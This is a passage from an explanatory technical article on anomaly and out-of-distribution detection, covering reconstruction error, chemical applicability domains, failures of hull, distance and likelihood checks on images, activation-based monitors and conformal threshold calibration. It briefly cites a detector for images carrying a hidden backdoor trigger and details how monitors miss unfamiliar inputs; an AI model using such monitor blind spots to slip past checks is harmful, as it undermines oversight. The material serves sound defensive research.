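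The last approach compresses an input and tries to rebuild it. The score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version *x̂*:

*s*(*x*) = ((*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*_d − *x̂*_d)²)/*d*.

PCA can compress an input and rebuild it by keeping only a few components, and an autoencoder does the same with a neural network. A method fitted to normal data should rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. With only the first component, the healthy pump at (2, 2) comes back unchanged, with an error of 0, while the blocked pipe comes back as (0, 0), with an error of 4. The component that hid the fault from the tilted box now reveals it, because the guard measures what was lost in compression.

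The same calculation gives an error of 0 for (20, 20), a pump at 3,500 revolutions per minute delivering 140 litres per minute. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that this is a general flaw of PCA and of autoencoders without non-linear units. These methods return any point on the line or plane spanned by the kept components unchanged. That line or plane has no end, so an input can be any distance from the data and still have an error of 0. They showed the same failure for a simple autoencoder with ReLU units on data that lie along a diagonal, much like the pump's, and also found it in experiments on less tidy data. Limits of ±3 on the two readings would reject (20, 20), so it is worth keeping a box test alongside a reconstruction score.

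In the table below, *n* is the number of reference examples, *d* the number of quantities and *m* the number of components kept.

| Score | What the guard stores | Work per input | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted box | *m* directions and 2*m* bounds | about *m* × *d* steps | one tilted block |
| Convex hull | the corner points, up to *n* | one optimisation over those points | one solid cloud with few quantities |
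| Distance to centre | *d* averages | about *d* steps | one round cloud |
| Mahalanobis distance, leverage | the averages and a *d* × *d* matrix | about *d*² steps | one elliptical cloud |
| Nearest neighbours | all *n* examples | up to *n* × *d* steps | any shape, with even density |
| Kernel density | all *n* examples | up to *n* × *d* steps | any shape, with few quantities |
| Isolation forest | the cuts in every tree | one comparison per level of each tree | many quantities on different scales |
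| Support vector data description | the support vectors | *d* steps per support vector | curved regions, with a suitable kernel |
| Reconstruction error | the components or the network | one compression and rebuilding | data close to a line, plane or curved surface |

### Why chemists must state a domain

Chemists call the region where they trust a model its applicability domain. Their models, called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships), predict a property such as toxicity from descriptors, numbers that describe a molecule. A model trained on one family of compounds may not make useful predictions for another.

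REACH, the European Union's law on chemicals, came into force in 2007. It encourages the use of QSAR predictions where experimental data are lacking, partly to reduce animal testing, provided that the model's validity is justified. Regulators then have no measurement to check the prediction against, so they need evidence that the model's accuracy on known compounds carries over to the new one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles for validating QSAR models in 2004, and the third is "a defined domain of applicability". Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) point out in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* that the fourth principle, on measures of accuracy, depends heavily on the third.

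*ExNCDIA*, a recent paper on a model that predicts which drugs cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, still treats the applicability domain as a core OECD requirement, but many developers leave it out. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* that predict thyroid hormone disruption found that 32 models, about 37% of the total, had no explicit domain. The OECD principle does not specify which score to use, and the review found no universally accepted method.

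### An early controlled comparison

Sahigara and colleagues applied ten checks to the same models and compounds. The models predict the logarithm of the bioconcentration factor, which measures how strongly a chemical builds up in living things. An earlier project had randomly divided 473 compounds into 378 for training and 95 for testing. The researchers added a second test set of 108 compounds from other software, after removing those that overlapped with the training data. These compounds were less like the training data than those in the first test set.

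The results below are for Model 2, a neural network with five descriptors. *Q*² measures the model's accuracy on the compounds that a check accepts. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the training average. The researchers set the thresholds for the distance and density scores from percentiles of the training data.

| Check | Flagged of 95 | *Q*² on the rest | Flagged of 108 | *Q*² on the rest |
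|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.797 | 0 | 0.616 |
| Box | 0 | 0.797 | 2 | 0.678 |
| Tilted box | 2 | 0.804 | 3 | 0.688 |
| Distance to centre | 7 | 0.802 | 12 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | 0.791 | 5 | 0.624 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 8 | 0.797 | 13 | 0.745 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 0.789 | 31 | 0.721 |
| Kernel density | 29 | 0.831 | 46 | 0.766 |

On the first test set, a flag from the hull or nearest-neighbour check was little indication of a worse prediction. The model's typical error was slightly smaller on the 22 compounds outside the hull than on those inside, and rejecting the eight compounds that the nearest-neighbour check flagged left *Q*² unchanged. The density check did pick out worse predictions, but it rejected 31% of the compounds. The data were split at random, so the test compounds were ordinary ones. With five descriptors, 23% of them lay outside the hull of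 the other 378 compounds, which is a rough estimate of the hull check's false-alarm rate.

The checks worked better on the second set, where the model did worse on the flagged compounds than on the accepted ones for every check. The two compounds that the box flagged had a typical error 1.8 logarithmic units larger than the rest, a factor of about 60. Much of the improvement came from a few compounds that several checks flagged and whose values the model badly underestimated. The nearest-neighbour check raised *Q*² by 0.129 with 13 alarms. The density check raised it by 0.150 with 46 alarms, but discarding the flagged compounds would have removed 43% of the predictions.

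The Mahalanobis distance worked very well on the pump but was among the weakest checks here. It flagged fewer of the 108 compounds than the plain distance to the centre did and barely improved the accuracy, possibly because unusual combinations of descriptors did not matter much to this model. Correlations among the training compounds may only reflect which chemicals people happened to test, whereas the pump's speed and flow are physically related, and a blocked pipe breaks that relation.

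The ranking also changed between models. For the project's other model, with the same 108 compounds, the density check raised *Q*² from 0.633 to 0.813, while the nearest-neighbour check raised it only to 0.656. With test sets this small, a few compounds can account for such differences. The researchers recommended examining the results of all possible approaches before assessing new compounds.

Checks that use the same method can give different results depending on their settings. In *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013) ran six density checks with different kernels and widths on Model 2's 95 test compounds, and the checks flagged between 4 and 29 of them. One Gaussian kernel with a fixed width flagged 10, and another whose width the researchers had tuned by cross-validation flagged 29.

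The 2013 paper mainly proposed giving each training compound its own threshold, based on its distances to its neighbours. A new compound passes if it is within the threshold of at least one training compound. Training compounds in crowded regions keep a normal threshold, while isolated ones get the smallest in the set, so an input can pass by its closeness to an outlier only if the two are almost identical. This check flagged 4 of the 95 compounds and left *Q*² at 0.803, about the same as with the older checks, which flagged more compounds.

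Engineers can now try many of these scores without implementing them. The Milano Chemometrics and QSAR Research Group, which ran both comparisons, offers a free toolbox, and the open-source library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) includes 11 checks.

### What newer comparisons add

Older scoring methods remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data. *ICLAD* (2026) reports that deep models do not consistently beat strong classical methods on such data, and *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) counts isolation forests, nearest neighbours and one-class support vector machines among the competitive baselines.

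No scoring method is best on every data set. *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that an isolation forest scored 0.91 on the Annthyroid data set, compared with 0.69 for nearest neighbours and 0.56 for a one-class support vector machine. On the Cardio data set, the support vector machine scored highest at 0.97, and the forest scored 0.92.

The data can matter more than the method. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives these AUROC values for records from a bank's marketing campaign and for network traffic that includes denial-of-service attacks:

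| Score | Bank marketing | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.617 | 0.964 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.607 | 0.983 |
| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.993 |

The three methods differ by at most 0.12 on either dataset, but each gains at least 0.26 from one dataset to the other. An engineer who picks the best method from a published ranking may therefore learn little about how well it will work on a new problem.

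Schultz and colleagues tested their density score on four collections of materials data and one artificial dataset, using four kinds of model on each. Errors generally grew as the score rose. When they labelled individual predictions as good or bad by the size of the error, the score was somewhat informative about the label in all 20 combinations of data and model. They then chose each cut-off to maximise F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are good against the share of good predictions that are accepted. F1 exceeded 0.7 in 18 of the 20 cases, but it can be high even for a check that accepts everything if most predictions are good. The published figures imply that the chosen cut-off accepted practically every prediction in seven of the 20 cases.

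Materials researchers already use this check. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) automatically moves candidate materials outside the domain down the queue for computationally demanding follow-up calculations. A false alarm there means a missed candidate, which is easier to tolerate than an unnecessary emergency stop.

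In *Beyond Heuristics*, Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026) ran 44 models on about 500,000 chemicals from a US Environmental Protection Agency database. The software gave each prediction a domain index from 0 to 1, which combines similarity to the training data with range checks and other tests. Half of the 22 million predictions scored below 0.5, and fewer than 2% reached the highest band, above 0.85. The researchers call such indices heuristic because different implementations can give the same compound different values and none guarantees how close a prediction is to the truth.

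A similar gap appears in *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction*, which covers PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The model was about as accurate on the quarter of test compounds least similar to its training data as on the middle half, and only slightly better on the most similar quarter. However, most of the 20,793 untested compounds in the library were further from the training data than any test compound, so that result doesn't justify trusting the model on them.

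A domain check can also work against a project's goal. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) describes a search for new scents in which a generator proposes molecules and a model predicts whether they smell. The model gave 18,992 candidates a probability above 99% of having a smell. Of these, 7% fell outside the domain at the standard threshold and 44% at a stricter one. The check tended to reject the most novel molecules because they had structures absent from the training set. It also could not replace a safety test. A separate screen found chemically reactive compounds, and 81% of them were inside the domain, since similarity to the training molecules does not show whether a compound is safe to inhale.

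## Do these checks work on images and other inputs with many dimensions?

The pump had two readings and the chemists' neural network had five descriptors, but a colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Most of the checks described so far work badly on pixel values, so engineers usually apply them to the network's activations instead. This works much better, but the guard then misses anything that the network has discarded.

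### Ranges, distances and hulls on raw pixels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten categories, such as dogs, horses and trucks. Each photograph is stored as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. Across the 50,000 training photographs, almost every pixel is nearly black in one and nearly white in another, so the observed bounds cover almost the whole scale. A box test against these bounds would accept a grey square, a screen of random noise or a picture of a house number.

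Checking average brightness does not help much either. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs of the same size. The average brightness of the two collections differed by fewer than 38 levels at every pixel.

Distance checks have a different problem: when inputs have many dimensions, all the reference examples can be almost equally far from a new input. Suppose an input has *d* independent quantities, each with a standard normal distribution. The distance between two random examples averages about √(2*d*), but its standard deviation stays at about 1 however large *d* becomes. With ten quantities, the average is 4.4, so a neighbour at a distance of 2 is clearly close. With 3,072 quantities, the average is 78.4, and even among 50,000 reference examples, the nearest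 would be roughly 75 away from a new input and the furthest roughly 82.

Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so the distances between photographs differ more than they would if each pixel varied independently. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that two CIFAR-10 training images are 4,838 apart on average, while the closest pair are 701 apart. But the distance between two photographs often doesn't reflect how much the difference between them matters. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 levels, a harmless change, moves it by 20 × √3,072, or about 1,109. Adding an object that covers 36 pixels and changes their values by 100 levels moves it slightly less, by 100 × √108, or about 1,039.

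A convex hull has the opposite fault to a box and rejects almost every input. With the same *d* standard normal quantities, a new input lies about √*d* from the centre of the data. Along the line from the centre through that input, the reference examples' positions follow a standard normal distribution, and the largest of 50,000 such values is typically about 4.2. With 30 quantities, √*d* is already 5.5, so the new input usually lies beyond every reference example in that direction and therefore outside the hull. The largest of *n* values grows only about as fast as √(2 ln *n*), so the reference set would have to grow exponentially with *d* to prevent this.

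*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of the reference points if there are more than 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

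Photographs may face the same problem, even though they fill only a small and perhaps simple part of the space of all possible pixel values. In a test on artificial data along a bent curve, where a single number fixes each point's position, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially. This number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a bent curve can extend into many dimensions.

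They then tested real images from CIFAR, MNIST (handwritten digits), and ImageNet (over a million photographs). They took either a patch from the centre of each image or a shrunken copy, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they kept more pixels, and became negligible long before they reached the full image.

Using activations did not solve the problem. The researchers randomly chose 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 activations of ResNet-18, a common image classifier that had been trained on ImageNet. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull.

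| Test images | 10 activations | 20 activations | 30 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A hull check on 30 activations would therefore reject nearly every ordinary photograph. Classifiers still do well on such test images, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will perform.

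Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set. But the furthest CIFAR-10 test image was only about 3,500 from the hull, which is less than the average distance between two training images, and random points would be much further away. The distance to the hull may therefore be informative, even though a yes-or-no test would reject every test image.

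### Why unfamiliar images can get a higher likelihood

Kernel density estimation depends on distances, so it has the same difficulty with pixels. A deep generative model can learn the density of the training images instead, and a guard could then reject any input with a low density. One family of such models, called normalizing flows, computes the density exactly. A flow uses an invertible function *f* to turn an image *x* into numbers that should follow a simple distribution *p*_z, usually a standard normal one. The log density is

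log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det(∂*f*/∂*x*)|,

where the second term corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per number, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits on average, and pictures of house numbers needed 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the unfamiliar pictures. Images of a single colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.59 bits. Two other kinds of generative model also gave house numbers a higher likelihood, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

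A guard that used this likelihood would be much worse than guessing. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on this pair of datasets. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would fix this case but break others. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs got a lower likelihood than the house numbers, so the reversed guard would tend to miss them.

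The explanation is that house numbers have about the same average as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around it. Suppose a model gives every number a standard normal density. If a dataset has an average of zero and a variance of *v*, its average log density per number is

−½ ln(2π) − *v*/2.

Data like the training set have a variance of 1. Data with a variance of 0.8 gain 0.1 in log-likelihood per number, which adds up to about 307 over 3,072 numbers. The researchers derived a similar result for a simplified version of Glow. They tested a prediction of that result by making images greyer, which reduces their variance, and the likelihood rose as expected.

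The geometry of high-dimensional spaces helps explain this. A 3,072-dimensional standard normal distribution is densest at its centre, but random examples lie about 55.4 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so almost none are near it. A plain grey image can be at the densest point and still resemble nothing in the reference set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that a very high likelihood also counts against the input. Their test detected the unfamiliar images in several cases where a simple likelihood test fails.

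A better generative model would not necessarily help. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity that shows why. If *P* is the distribution of familiar images, *Q* that of unfamiliar ones and *p* the model's density, then

E_P[log *p*] − E_Q[log *p*] = KL(*Q*‖*p*) − KL(*P*‖*p*) + H(*Q*) − H(*P*).

KL measures how far a distribution is from the model, and H is entropy, roughly how varied and complex the images are. Even for a perfect model, where KL(*P*‖*p*) is zero, the whole expression can be negative if the unfamiliar images are simple enough. The unfamiliar images then get the higher likelihood on average. This fits the finding in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) that simple images get the highest likelihoods and complex images the lowest.

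To fix this, Kim and Yoon proposed adding noise to each image before measuring its likelihood, with more noise the less the image's activations resemble those of stored reference images. This restored the expected order, but it worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise. The detection must therefore have come from the comparison with the reference activations, so a guard might as well use that comparison directly.

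Likelihood works much better as a score for tables than for images. Kim and colleagues tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, and its average AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of 14 methods. On one dataset, about yeast, its AUROC was below 0.5, as it was for most of the other methods. The researchers attribute the better results on tables to fewer dimensions, under 100 for most of these datasets, and weaker correlations between columns.

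### Drawing boxes round activations

The layers near a classifier's output tend to give similar activations for images of the same category, even when the pixels differ greatly. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) used this to make the box test usable again by applying it to activations instead of pixels. They build the test after training the network.

1. They run the training images through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer, separately for each class. They keep only images that the network classifies correctly.
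2. They divide each class's activations into clusters with *k*-means, a standard method that groups nearby points. They keep adding clusters until another one brings little improvement.
3. They draw the tightest possible box round each cluster, from the lowest to the highest value of every neuron.
4. For a new image, the guard takes the network's predicted class and checks whether the activations lie in at least one of that class's boxes. If they do not, it raises an alarm.

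The clusters matter because a single box round two separate groups would also accept everything between them.

The paper illustrates this with a layer of two neurons. Five training inputs of class A give the activations (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). With one cluster, the box for class A runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. The box for class B runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. If the network assigns a new input to class A, the guard accepts it at (0.02, 0.35), which is inside the box for A. The guard raises an alarm at (0.20, 0.40), which is in neither box, and at (0.40, 0.48), which is in the box for B.

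The researchers tested the guard on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They trained each network on only some of the classes and then tested it on all of them. For comparison, they tried rejecting predictions with a confidence below 90% or 99%. This did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few of the classes, because its confidence was often just as high on images from the other classes. The box guard took less than a millisecond per image, even when it monitored several layers.

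The traffic signs were harder because there were fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to show the full range of each neuron. The researchers therefore used coarser clusters and made the boxes 10% larger. The false-alarm formula for observed ranges predicts that a single box would reject about 17% of normal images, given about 900 images per class and 84 independent neurons. Dividing the images among several boxes raises that rate.

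More complicated shapes brought little benefit. The researchers tried octagons, which also limit the sums and differences of pairs of neuron values. On MNIST, boxes on four layers detected more new classes than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the octagons.

### Counting the neurons outside their range

A single neuron just outside its range is enough to make a box guard reject an image. Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, count such neurons instead. Their method has no classes or clusters, only one range for each neuron *j*:

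*I*_j = [*Q*_j(*σ*), *Q*_j(1 − *σ*)].

*Q*_j(*σ*) is the value below which a share *σ* of the neuron's activations on the reference set falls. The anomaly score is

*s*(*x*) = the number of neurons *j* whose activation *a*_j(*x*) lies outside *I*_j.

With *σ* at 1%, about 2% of normal activations fall outside each range. If the guard monitors 2,000 neurons, a normal input puts about 40 of them out of range on average. The researchers suggest raising an alarm when 10% of the neurons are out of range, which is 200 here. Small deviations in many neurons are therefore less likely to cause a false alarm than in a box test.

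Ranges on neurons can also catch combinations that ranges on inputs miss. For example, a neuron that subtracts the pump's standardised flow from its speed would reveal the blocked pipe, as the tilted box did. Even without training, a large layer of random combinations will probably contain a similar neuron. That may be why the method beat almost all the competing methods on average even when it used untrained networks. Training improved the results further.

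The main test compared RangeAD with 18 other methods on 12 tabular datasets. With the weakest of three network sizes, RangeAD had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.76 for the best competitor, an autoencoder. The researchers chose datasets with at least 30 features on which their classifier was at least 70% accurate, so the result is weaker evidence for tables with fewer features or for less accurate classifiers. RangeAD scored a whole test set in about 2 milliseconds, while the fastest competitor took 3.7 milliseconds and the autoencoder took roughly 100 times as long as RangeAD. These times leave out running the classifier, which the system has to do anyway.

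For images, the researchers used a vision transformer, a type of large image network, that others had trained on ImageNet. They monitored 17,664 neurons. The unfamiliar images were photographs of space and optical illusions involving animals. They also tested a sound classifier, with gunshots as the anomaly among ordinary city noises. The AUROC values below are for *σ* = 0.1%.

| Anomalies | RangeAD | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | Deep support vector data description |
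|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| Space photographs | 0.959 | 0.498 | 0.186 | 0.676 |
| Both kinds of image | 0.970 | 0.660 | 0.427 | 0.683 |
| Gunshots | 0.914 | 0.694 | 0.800 | 0.793 |

The isolation forest did slightly better on the illusions, but these were easy for every method. On space photographs it did no better than guessing. Much as in the likelihood problem, the autoencoder usually scored these photographs as more normal than the familiar images, probably because a mostly black picture is easy to rebuild.

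RangeAD took about 0.013 seconds to score the images, the isolation forest about 0.8 seconds and the autoencoder about four minutes. The accuracy figures in the table are not fully comparable, because the two deep competitors used only a tenth of the reference images due to memory limits. The familiar test images also came from an ImageNet subset of ten easy categories, and the network had probably seen many of them in training. Ordinary new photographs might get higher anomaly scores.

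### Distances between activations

The Mahalanobis distance needs one change to work on a classifier's activations, because they form a separate cloud for each class. The guard stores an average *μ*_c for every class *c* and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. If *φ*(*x*) stands for the activations just before the output, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

*s*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*φ*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*φ*(*x*) − *μ*_c).

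*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested this on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five sets of unfamiliar images. With each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the check missed 20% to 96% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the network.

One cause was variation in the length of the activation vector *φ*(*x*). The method assumes that each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance. With about a thousand activations, the length should then hardly vary within a class, but in many networks it varied a lot. Short vectors got low anomaly scores whether the image was familiar or not, and plain images tend to produce short vectors. One network failed 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, such as all-black ones, because at least 10% of the images in each of those 14 tests passed as familiar.

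The researchers' remedy is to divide every activation vector by its length before doing anything else, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). The same network then passed all 17 tests. The average miss rates over the 44 networks were:

| Score | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance after dividing by length | 34.9% |

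On 30 of the 44 networks, the corrected distance had the lowest miss rate of the methods tested. It still accepted about a third of the unfamiliar images on average, and 18% with the best network. *Mahalanobis++* is now a reference point for newer scores. For example, *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) follows its test procedure and adds a score for the path that an image's activations take through the layers.

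Describing the familiar activations more accurately does not always improve detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), researchers gradually replaced the covariance matrix of an ImageNet network with one that treats every direction alike. The fit to the familiar data got worse, but detection steadily improved. In the pump example, the same replacement would have hidden the blocked pipe.

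The nearest-neighbour method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) also divides the activations by their length, then scores each input by its distance to the *k*-th closest training image. With 1,024 activations and a million training images, the guard must store about a billion numbers, compared with about 1.5 million for the Mahalanobis distance with 1,000 classes. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the computation needed to compare each input with the training images as a drawback, though approximate search can find neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds.

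Among the methods that need no retraining, nearest neighbours did best in the original evaluation on OpenOOD, a common benchmark for these detectors, according to *COMBOOD* (2026). The paper's own method combines nearest neighbours with a Mahalanobis distance, and it did better in most of the paper's comparisons.

Boxes are also competitive when they give a graded score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) keeps a set of boxes for each class, as *Outside the Box* does, but counts how many bounds an image crosses in the box that fits it best. The table compares its AUROC values on OpenOOD with those that *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports for nearest neighbours. "Far" images are clearly different, such as digits or textures, while "near" images are photographs of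 other everyday things.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Box count | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.945 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.907 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.880 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.775 | 0.802 |

Both methods did worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. When unfamiliar photographs are similar to familiar ones, the box count ranks the unfamiliar photograph below the familiar one in more than a fifth of pairs.

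### What the network discards

A network that reduces an image from 3,072 numbers to 64 activations loses some of the information in the image. If each activation were a weighted sum of the pixel values, there would be at least 3,008 independent ways to change the image without changing any activation. ReLU units lose more information because they turn every negative number into zero.

Activations are useful partly because a classifier's training does little to preserve details such as the exact position of a cat or the colour of the wall behind it, so harmless changes of this kind affect the anomaly score less than they would with pixels. But activations may also lose differences that didn't help the classifier separate its categories. For example, if a network learns to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by their redness alone, a red ball could produce the same activations as a ripe tomato.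 Every method in this section would then give the two the same score, so no threshold could separate them. The pump's first principal component hid the blocked pipe in the same way.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their guard cannot recognise a new kind of object whose activations fall inside a box, and suggest running another detector in parallel. Another option is to monitor earlier layers, which retain more of the original image. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added three earlier layers to the last one, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.835 to 0.900 for far images but fell from 0.796 to 0.771 for near images. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which differ little between photographs of everyday things, so they mostly add noise for near images.

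Simple measurements of the whole image, such as the amount of edges, do not depend on what information the network keeps from the image. Measuring the amount of edges exposed the tape over the lens of DLR's drone, and a guard can do this alongside any score based on the network's activations with very little extra computation.

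## Where is the alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

Engineers must choose a threshold before a score, such as a Mahalanobis distance or a count of crossed bounds, can trigger an alarm. A high AUROC does not determine what that threshold should be.

### Common rules

The simplest rule sets the threshold to the highest score among *n* known-good inputs. A new normal input then raises an alarm only if its score is the highest of all *n* + 1, which happens with probability 1/(*n* + 1). As with an observed range, one corrupt record can push the threshold so high that the guard never raises an alarm.

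A percentile is less sensitive to corrupt records. The chest X-ray guard's threshold was the 95th percentile of scores for its known-good images, so about 5% of normal images should score above it. Benchmarks often use the same percentile, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) does.

Another rule sets the threshold at a multiple of the mean score. Chemists, for example, set the warning level for leverage at three times the average. The false-alarm rate of such a rule depends on how the scores are distributed. With 1,000 reference examples and normally distributed data, the leverage rule flags about 1.8% of normal inputs when each input has two quantities, but only 0.04% when each has ten.

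A related rule sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean score. *DetectViT* (2026) uses this rule to catch images containing a hidden trigger that an attacker has trained a network to respond to. It needs as few as 64 clean images, because its scores roughly follow a normal distribution, in which only 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. Using the largest of 64 scores as the threshold would give a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. But the three-standard-deviation rule is unreliable for scores with a different distribution. The pump's squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the threshold would be 8, and 1.8% of normal readings would exceed it instead of 0.13%.

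### Why the guard needs separate calibration data

All these rules can fail if engineers compute the scores on the same examples they used to fit the guard. For example, in a nearest-neighbour guard with *k* = 1, every reference example is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0, so the largest reference score is 0 and almost every new input would raise an alarm.

The problem is less obvious with other scores. Suppose engineers fit a Mahalanobis distance to 50 examples of 20 normally distributed quantities. The average squared distance is 19.6 for those examples but 35.7 for new inputs from the same distribution, because the fitted mean and covariance matrix reflect random variation in the 50 examples.

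*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) splits the known-good data into two parts. It fits the guard on one part and computes scores on the other, the calibration set. Neither the calibration inputs nor the new inputs influence the fit, so their scores are comparable.

A random split can put very similar inputs in both parts of a data set. To avoid this, Dario and colleagues kept all the images of a runway together when they divided their images to train and validate the runway detector. A guard's calibration set should be separated in the same way, with similar inputs kept together.

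### The conformal p-value

A conformal p-value compares a new input's score *s* with the *n* calibration scores *s*₁ to *s*_n:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores *s*_i ≥ *s*)/(*n* + 1).

If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, *p* is 3/100, or 0.03. A small *p* means that few known-good inputs looked as strange as the new one.

The guarantee rests on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the calibration inputs and the new input are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. If no scores are tied, the new score is then equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest of the *n* + 1. The p-value is its rank divided by *n* + 1, so for any whole number *k* from 1 to *n* + 1,

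P(*p* ≤ *k*/(*n* + 1)) = *k*/(*n* + 1).

A guard that raises an alarm when *p* ≤ *α* therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most *α*. Ties can only lower the rate. The bound holds for any score and any data distribution.

With 99 calibration scores and *α* = 5%, the rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a guard with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration examples to ever raise an alarm.

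### What the guarantee leaves out

The false-alarm rate of *α* is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. They normally have only one, and its rate may be higher. Bates and colleagues explain that the actual rate follows a Beta(*ℓ*, *n* + 1 − *ℓ*) distribution if the scores have no ties, where *ℓ* is (*n* + 1)*α* rounded down. With 100 calibration examples and a nominal rate of 10%, the actual rate exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in 18. With 1,600 examples and a nominal rate of 1%, it exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of sets. The spread of the actual rate relative to *α* is roughly 1/√(*nα*), so low false-alarm rates need large calibration sets.

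The researchers also adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment raises the p-values, which makes the guard less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration examples, one version raises a p-value from 0.025 to about 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.005.

No version guarantees a detection rate. A guard that scored inputs at random would have exactly the guaranteed false-alarm rate, but with *α* set to 1% it would catch only 1% of anomalies. The detection rate depends on whether the guard scores anomalies higher than normal inputs, and the calibration set contains no anomalies to test this on.

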